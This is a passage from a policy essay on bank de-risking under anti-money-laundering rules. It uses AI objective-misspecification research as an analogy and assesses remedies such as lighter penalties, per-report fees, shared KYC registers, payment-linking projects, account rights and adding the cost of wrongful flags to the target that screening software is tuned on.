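An economist could fairly say that this is an ordinary externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who have no part in it, and that AI vocabulary adds nothing. Amodei and colleagues come close to agreeing when they write that avoiding side effects is a proxy for what people really care about, which is avoiding negative externalities. Others reached the economic diagnosis without drawing on AI research. According to the Charity & Security Network, a report by the Global Center on Cooperative Security and Oxfam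 America called de-risking a market failure.

The case also differs from the pattern in who gets hurt. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell begin with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved. Midas suffered from what his own objective left out, but in de-risking the bank sets the objective and other people suffer, so shareholders may see little wrong. The comparison works better if the public is Midas, the AML rules are the wish and the bank carries them out. Even then, the public only added penalties to a business that already existed to make money, whereas a programmer gives a robot its objective.

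That makes the pattern too easy to find, because any firm that drops an unprofitable customer is optimizing an objective that leaves out the customer's loss. Nance and colleagues argue that efforts to curb de-risking should not focus mainly on AML. Even if they are right about the causes, the bank's objective still leaves out that loss. Fitting the pattern is therefore no evidence that AML rules caused the closures.

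People make the final decisions on alerts and on which clients to drop. Amodei and colleagues say that systems that only make recommendations usually have less potential to do harm than systems that control something directly. This is a strong objection to the claim that screening software caused de-risking, but a weaker one to the claim that the bank as a whole behaves like an optimizer, since the theorems don't depend on whether the optimizer is a machine. Still, a manager, unlike the robot in the model, can keep a charity's unprofitable account out of decency.

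Regulators also know about the harms the objective leaves out, whereas the designer in the vase example may not have thought of the vase. Rosenberg (2023), in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*, told officials from five other countries that de-risking hampers remittances, blocks humanitarian aid and pushes money out of the regulated system. She named profitability as the main cause and said that compliance costs affect it. CGAP's *FATF's Revised Inclusion Guidance* reports that the FATF acknowledged the harm more recently, in its draft guidance on financial inclusion.

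Knowing about an omission does not repair it, though, because in the model the robot's behaviour changes only when its objective does. According to Davis Polk, the Treasury says the government has limited authority over banks' business decisions. It is also possible that legislators know about the harm and accept it as a consequence of fighting crime. That would be a policy choice, open to criticism, rather than a specification error.

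Finally, other firms may take on the customers, and Ağca and colleagues have the best evidence on this. The number of bank branches in the designated counties stayed stable as large banks replaced small ones. Large banks made 14% more loans to small firms under a federal programme for local lending, and total lending under the programme did not change significantly relative to other counties. The number of small businesses, wages in local services and property prices all rose relative to elsewhere. The researchers suggest that the large banks may have been better lenders.

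For these borrowers, tighter enforcement seems to have done no general harm and possibly some good. But the loss of one money transfer operator's account would barely change a county's total lending. Operators serving Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia told GAO they had lost accounts. A client can't switch to another bank when every bank applies much the same rule to it. Just Security's *Treasury Is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking* makes this point about Somali-American operators, and says such near-total exclusion is arguably a more serious problem than the one the Treasury's strategy focuses on.

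### What the AI framing adds

The optimizer pattern adds very little to the explanation of why banks close accounts. The exit rule and the idea of an externality already explain the closures, and both predate it.

The pattern is more useful for thinking about software. The two AI papers distinguish how well a system pursues its target from whether the target is the right one. Vendors and banks often present false alerts as the problem and accuracy as the solution, but a more accurate system can still have the wrong target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition about minimums also shifts attention from the average customer, who can usually go elsewhere, to the customer with no alternative.

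The optimizer framing could matter more if banks automate the decision to close accounts. Now, a manager who hesitates over a charity or a long-standing client brings in considerations the bank never wrote down. A program that closes accounts by the exit rule would apply only its terms.

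## Ways to make banks count the cost of exclusion

Governments can change each term of the exit rule, R < D + nk + pF, which compares a client's revenue (R) with the cost of due diligence (D), the cost of alerts (nk) and the expected penalty (pF). The hypothetical money transfer operator initially lost its bank $15,000 a year. The table shows how several remedies would change that figure, using effects that are also invented.

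| Change | Yearly result for the bank |
| --- | --- |
| None | −$15,000 |
| Half the chance of a penalty | −$10,000 |
| Half the cost of due diligence | −$7,500 |
| 60% fewer alerts | +$3,000 |
| All three of these changes | +$15,500 |
| $100 fee for each suspicious activity report | −$18,000 |
| Public grant of $20,000 a year | +$5,000 |

The fee row assumes that 5% of the operator's 600 alerts end in a report. Large banks want lighter penalties, but these alone would not keep this account open.

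### Lighter penalties

The US Treasury is trying to lower the chance that a bank is penalised. The AML programme rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would reserve most major action for significant or systemic failures. To make supervision more consistent, federal bank regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before certain supervisory or enforcement actions, according to a summary by FinCEN (2026). Commenters on a 2024 version, which FinCEN has dropped, feared that examiners would punish banks for moving resources away from low-risk customers.

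A law Congress enacted in January 2021 requires the Treasury, when it sets minimum standards for AML programmes, to consider among other things that serving people with poor access to banks and allowing remittances are "key policy goals of the United States". FinCEN argues that its proposal meets this duty by giving banks room to avoid one-size-fits-all policies that shut out whole categories of customers. But the duty falls on the Treasury, so a bank that drops an honest operator doesn't break it.

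A binding limit on regulators should reassure banks more than speeches have, but it would still leave them exposed to prosecutors and state regulators. In the U.S. Bank case, most of the $613 million went to the Justice Department. Large penalties have also continued. Morrison Foerster report that in August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, the agency's largest penalty against a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act, and that New York's regulator had taken $50 million from Swedbank in July for withholding information. Neither penalty contradicts the proposed policy, since UBS's violations were willful and Swedbank had not been candid, but a nervous compliance officer may notice only the amounts.

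The main objection is that banks will detect less money laundering. In Takáts's model, a bank reports nothing if the fine is too low. With the earlier invented numbers, a bank that spends $5 on monitoring each payment does not start reporting until the fine passes about $2,300. Nobody knows this threshold for real banks, so a government that cuts fines to help honest customers could cut them too far without noticing.

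*Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reported in December that the FATF and two other international bodies had concluded that the United States is falling short in combating money laundering and terrorist financing. The evaluation describes the country at the time of a visit in March 2026 (FATF, 2026), so it does not assess the proposal made in April, but it does make that proposal harder to defend abroad.

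A government could instead protect any bank that follows a set procedure. If a bank had visited an operator, checked its licence and tested its AML programme, the authorities would not penalise the bank for what the operator's customers later did. This would bring p close to zero in return for a known amount of due diligence. But banks might carry out the listed steps and stop thinking, and launderers might learn the steps. The Treasury says it wants to get away from this kind of box-ticking.

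The 2021 law contains a narrow protection of this type. A bank is not liable under the Bank Secrecy Act for keeping an account open if a law enforcement agency has asked it to in writing. This lets the police watch suspects. It does not protect a bank that serves an honest operator in whom the police have no interest, because the bank will not receive such a request.

### A fee for each report

Takáts proposed charging banks a fee for each report and lowering the fines. In the earlier example with a $100,000 fine, not reporting an almost certainly innocent payment costs the bank $6 more on average than reporting it. A $10 fee makes not reporting cheaper, so the bank stops reporting these payments. It still reports suspicious ones, because not reporting one costs about $4,170. Any fee between roughly $6 and $4,100 would have the same effect, so the government wouldn't need to set it precisely.

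A fee that improves reporting could still increase de-risking, because real banks, unlike the bank in that model, can close accounts. The fee would add to the cost of keeping an unusual customer. Even after a 60% cut in alerts, the hypothetical operator would trigger 12 reports a year, so a fee above $250 per report would turn the bank's $3,000 profit from that customer into a loss. Refunding the fee for useful reports would not help much, because investigators can't use reports about honest customers.

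There is little practical experience with such measures. Britain has charged banks and other regulated firms an economic crime levy since 2022, but the levy depends on a firm's revenue, so a firm pays no more for filing an extra suspicious activity report.

American authorities have relaxed the duty to report suspicious activity. In October 2025 guidance, FinCEN and the bank regulators confirmed that a bank has to report possible attempts to evade reporting thresholds only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect such an attempt. JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* suggests that the expectation that banks will drop customers with many reports may have caused some customers to lose access to banking. If banks filed fewer weak reports, fewer customers would reach the number at which a bank automatically drops them.

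FinCEN's clarification about repeated reports could instead lead to more closures. American Banker's commentary *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships* predicts that some clients will become less appealing to banks. One possible reason is that repeated reports gave a bank a routine way to keep a doubtful customer while protecting itself. Without that routine, the bank has to decide whether it trusts the customer. Comparing closures among repeatedly reported customers before and after October 2025 would help settle the matter, but because the reports are secret, only banks and the authorities could do this.

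### Shared records

Several banks often collect the same documents from the same client. A shared register, called a KYC ("know your customer") utility, would let the client supply them once. Suppose ten correspondents each spend $15,000 a year checking one respondent bank. If a shared file costs $20,000 to maintain and each correspondent still spends $6,000 on its own assessment, the total falls from $150,000 to $80,000.

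The saving depends on how many banks use the file. SWIFT opened a register for correspondent banking in 2014, which suits that business because a respondent bank often has several correspondents. When a money transfer operator has only one bank account, a register saves its bank nothing because no other bank uses the file. It would help the operator mainly if it lost that account, because a second bank could then review it at lower cost.

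In *Policy Responses to De-risking*, Woodsome, Ramachandran and colleagues (2018) asked regulators to settle how far banks may rely on such registers and who is liable if the information is wrong. If each bank remains liable, a cautious one will collect the documents again. The paper also suggested standard questionnaires for operators and charities, and asked whether an outside body could assess a client's risk as well as store the client's documents. A shared assessment would save more money than a shared file, but it would also spread mistakes. If the bank that confused Atilio Andrade's transfers with currency exchange had entered its mistaken finding in a common register, every bank he approached afterwards would have seen it.

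American law already protects banks that share information with each other about possible money laundering or terrorist financing, and FinCEN interprets this protection as covering fraud. Daniel Stipano, a former official of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told American Banker that no court has tested the protection and that customers can still sue (*Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*). The threat of a lawsuit gives banks some reason to be careful about what they share about a customer, but also a reason not to share information that might clear the customer.

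The United States has given up much of the register of company owners it was building. A law had required companies to tell FinCEN who owned them, but in August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted domestic companies, according to Morrison Foerster. The exemption saves these companies some paperwork, but banks cannot look up their owners in the register and have to ask the companies themselves.

In February 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring banks to identify and verify a company's owners again every time the company opened another account. A rule proposed on 17 November would make this permanent, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). The change should make small firms with several accounts slightly cheaper to serve, but it doesn't help an operator that can't open its first account.

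### One check per payment

Project Mandala, run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) with several central banks, tackles repeated checks on payments. Smets describes how it works:

1. The participating institutions store their compliance rules in a standard format.
2. For each payment, the sender's institution looks up all the rules that apply and checks the payment against them.
3. It issues a proof of compliance, which everyone else in the chain can verify while the parties' details stay private.

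Suppose the three banks that handle a transfer each wrongly stop 1% of honest payments. If their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them will stop about 3% of honest payments. If they use the same lists and similar software, they may all stop the same 1%, and staff will review each of those payments three times. A single check would reduce the number of stopped payments in the first case and the number of reviews in the second.

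The BIS first worked on Project Mandala with the central banks of Australia, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore. By October 2024 the project had reached what the BIS called the proof-of-concept stage. The tests covered sanctions screening and rules on moving capital across borders. A second phase began in November 2025 with new participants, including the central banks of France, India, Kuwait and the Philippines, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Project Mandala Enters Phase 2*. So far the project has shown that the technology works, but not that banks keep more clients when they use it.

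BIS's *Project Mandala* (2024) notes that each institution remains responsible for interpreting and applying the rules. A correspondent that still faces a penalty may therefore repeat the check even when it receives a proof of compliance. Sanctions screening is also easier than detecting laundering, because sanctions rules are a list, while suspicion of laundering depends on a customer's history, which the sender's bank sees only in part. A cheaper check on a payment also can't help an operator whose bank has already closed its account.

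### Simpler checks under the FATF standards

The FATF's February 2025 changes are meant to lower D for low-risk customers. Before then, countries that found lower risks could "decide to allow" simpler checks. Now they should allow and encourage them, according to *Updated FATF standards and financial inclusion*, a commentator's guide to the revision. The FATF also replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate" to describe how checks should relate to risk. FATF (2025) explained that it made the changes with the roughly 1.4 billion people without bank accounts in mind.

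This matters mostly because the FATF evaluates countries, and a government that fears a bad grade has little reason to let banks check less unless the evaluators approve. The FATF's guidance on financial inclusion, updated in June 2025, is non-binding, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance paper on anti-money laundering and terrorist financing measures* (2025). CGAP's *Revised FATF Guidance on Inclusion Finalized* nevertheless describes it as a useful reminder to evaluators of positions the FATF has held for some time.

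The benefit will go first to people whom a country already regards as low-risk, such as a villager opening a small savings account. The British Virgin Islands regulator, the BVI Financial Services Commission, reminds firms in its slides *Revisions to Recommendation 1* (2025) that financial inclusion products must still reduce the risks firms have identified. An operator that sends money to Somalia would rarely qualify for simpler checks. A bank may also decline to use these checks, because they save little on a small account and a mistake could be expensive.

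National authorities have also tried to soften the effect of the FATF's country lists. FinCEN's *Financial Action Task Force Identifies Jurisdictions*, which passes on the latest lists, tells American banks not to use them as a basis for "wholesale or indiscriminate de-risking". Banks face no penalty for ignoring such notices. Lagarda and Verastegui's estimates, which cover listings up to 2024, show that money inflows still drop when the FATF publishes a listing.

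### American policy in two directions

The executive order of August 2025 against debanking has produced binding rules. In April and June 2026 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the National Credit Union Administration, which supervise banks and credit unions, published final rules that restrain their own staff. Supervisory staff may not require or encourage a bank to drop a customer because of the customer's political or religious views or protected speech. They also may not do so solely because the customer is in a lawful but politically disfavoured business that they think could harm the bank's reputation, as FinCEN and the other agencies note in their joint statement on suspicious activity reports.

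These rules remove one possible source of pressure on banks. They would not have kept the Somali operators' accounts open in 2015, because the regulator objected to the bank's AML controls, not to anyone's opinions. The rules also still allow a bank to drop an operator that costs more to check than it earns the bank.

President Trump's May 2026 order on immigrants, *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (White House, 2026), raises the cost of serving some customers. It cites small cross-border transfers as a means of financing terrorism and drug trafficking, and it allows the Treasury to treat the use of an individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number as a risk factor that calls for enhanced due diligence. If a personal account earns a bank $30 a year and the extra check costs $40, the bank loses money on an honest customer in the first year.

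FinCEN's November proposal on customer due diligence carries out part of this order, according to FDIC (2026). It would end repeated checks on company owners, specify what banks must learn about each owner, and confirm that banks can ask for more. Newsroom America does not list immigration status among the required details, but the order asked the Treasury to ensure that banks could seek it where relevant, so the power to ask for more may cover it. A small company owned by immigrants could then become cheaper to serve because of fewer repeated checks, but more expensive because of questions about immigration status.

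In September 2026 FinCEN renewed its AML order on cash transactions near the Mexican border until March 2027, but removed the counties in California and Arizona. In Texas and New Mexico the order now covers particular ZIP codes instead of whole counties. Operators outside these areas no longer have to file the extra reports it requires.

### Rights to an account and limits on closing one

A right to an account overrides the exit rule. Since 2016, European Union law has entitled anyone legally resident in the Union, including asylum seekers, to a basic payment account. But banks must not open an account if doing so would break AML rules, so a bank that can't complete its checks can lawfully refuse. The EU right covers only consumers, while France extends a similar right to companies and associations. If a bank turns one away, the central bank can name another that must provide basic services.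 The chosen bank may still close the account later on grounds such as suspected illegal use.

In a January 2022 opinion, the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, said that dropping whole categories of customers without considering individual risk could be a sign of poor risk management. It told national supervisors to engage more with the banks that did this and with the people affected, and asked EU lawmakers to clarify how the right to a basic account fits with AML duties.

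The authority followed this with guidelines in 2023, under which a bank should consider ways to reduce the risk before turning a customer away, and should record why it rejected those options. It can, for example, offer an asylum seeker an account with limits on transfers outside the EU. This is sensible for the bank and gives the asylum seeker somewhere to receive wages, but it does not help them send part of those wages home.

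Britain's new 90-day notice rule delays account closures, but a bank that wants to save $15,000 a year would still close the hypothetical operator's account, because keeping it through the notice period would add a one-time cost of only about $3,700. The notice is worth more to the customer than it costs the bank, provided another bank will take the customer. Dahabshiil needed a court order and a settlement to get more than the 60 days' notice that Barclays had offered.

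British banks must now give a reason as well, which may do more good than the notice. Andrade needed months to discover a mistake that he could have corrected with a few documents. American banks may explain a closure but don't have to. The British rule has exceptions for suspected serious crime and failed checks, which cover many of the closures described here, and it is too new for its effects to be known.

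A charge for each closure would make the bank take the customers' loss into account. In the earlier example, the operator's customers lose $240,000 a year. If the bank values a permanent loss of $15,000 a year at ten times the yearly amount, a single charge of a little over $150,000 would persuade it to keep the account. But the bank would have to pay the same charge to get rid of a crooked operator, unless someone could tell honest operators from crooked ones. The bank would also become very reluctant to accept new operators, since it might later have to pay to close their accounts. A yearly grant for serving such clients would not discourage banks from opening accounts, though taxpayers would have to fund it.

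### Accounts backed by governments

Governments in the Pacific have begun to pay for access to banking. In 2025 the Australian government agreed to guarantee up to A$2 billion of business in the region by the bank ANZ, which promised in return to stay for ten years. When the only bank in Nauru planned to leave, Australia arranged for the Commonwealth Bank to replace it under a treaty signed in December 2024. The World Bank has financed a project to strengthen correspondent banking in several Pacific countries, including a fallback service for a country that loses its last correspondent bank.

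These arrangements change a bank's revenue or its exposure to loss without changing the AML rules. Their main result so far has been to keep or attract particular banks. That is a real gain in a country with one bank, but it is little evidence that a small money transfer operator there can get an account. Australia also had a strategic reason to pay, because it didn't want Chinese banks to fill the gap. Somalia or Haiti may not find a rich neighbour with a similar reason.

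A public body can also run a remittance service itself. The state-owned Tonga Development Bank has sold online vouchers to Tongans in New Zealand, whose families collect the money in Tonga. Such a service still needs a bank account in New Zealand to receive the payments, so public ownership does not remove its dependence on private banks there.

Countries could also link their payment systems so that fewer transfers need a chain of correspondents. Project Nexus, which the BIS developed with several Asian central banks, connects domestic instant payment systems. Smets explains that each system connects once to Nexus to reach all the others, instead of building a separate link to each country. The sender's bank gets an exchange rate from a currency provider, Nexus verifies the recipient, and the second leg of the payment goes ahead if the compliance checks succeed. A non-profit company was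 set up in 2025 to run Nexus.

Nexus could make transfers much cheaper for people with bank accounts in the participating countries. A country first needs a fast domestic payment system, and someone has to hold money in both currencies. If the banks that would do this consider a country too risky, the link will carry few payments.

### Putting wrongful flags into the tuning target

A bank could also change what its software is set to optimize. Of the two invented monitoring rules in the section on alerts, the looser one catches 10 more illicit payments and flags about 15,000 more honest ones. If each missed payment carries an expected penalty of $100,000 and each alert costs $50 to review, the looser rule saves the bank $1 million in expected penalties and adds about $750,000 in review costs, so the bank chooses it.

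Now suppose that one false alert in 100 ends with the customer losing an account worth $2,000 to them. That adds an average of $20 to the cost of a false alert. The 15,000 extra alerts then cost $1.05 million, and the stricter test of suspicion becomes the better choice. In general the software would minimise

missed cases × m + false alerts × (k + w),

where m is the cost of a missed case, k the cost of a review and w the average loss to a customer who is wrongly flagged. Banks now set w at zero, or at whatever revenue they expect to lose. To serve the public, m would also have to be the harm done by the laundering and not the bank's expected fine.

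A single average for w would hide the people with the most to lose. A customer with three accounts barely notices a closure, while a family that depends on a corridor with one operator may lose its income. The bank would therefore have to count wrongful flags and closures separately for each corridor and each group of customers it can lawfully identify. Fairness tests like those described earlier can show whether a country label changes an alert, but the target also has to cover closures, since a bank can drop a customer who never triggered an alert.

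A bank can't count wrongful flags without knowing which flagged customers were honest, and investigators' decisions are an imperfect guide to that. It also has no reason to choose a high value for w, because it would be spending its own money to spare customers. A supervisor would have to set the value, or at least publish the counts so that customers and governments could compare banks.

British rules come closest to requiring banks to measure wrongful flags and closures by group and corridor and tune their software accordingly. The FCA expects firms to check automated screening for uneven effects, and it counts closures for financial crime, but not by group or corridor. In Australia, the main financial regulators recommended in 2022 that the government collect data on debanking. New York's Part 504 does not require figures on false alerts by type of customer. None of these measures creates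 the full duty, though a supervisor elsewhere may impose one or ask banks for such figures in private. The FCA could start with a small change to its annual return, asking banks to record the main country each dropped customer sent money to and whether the bank had confirmed any crime.
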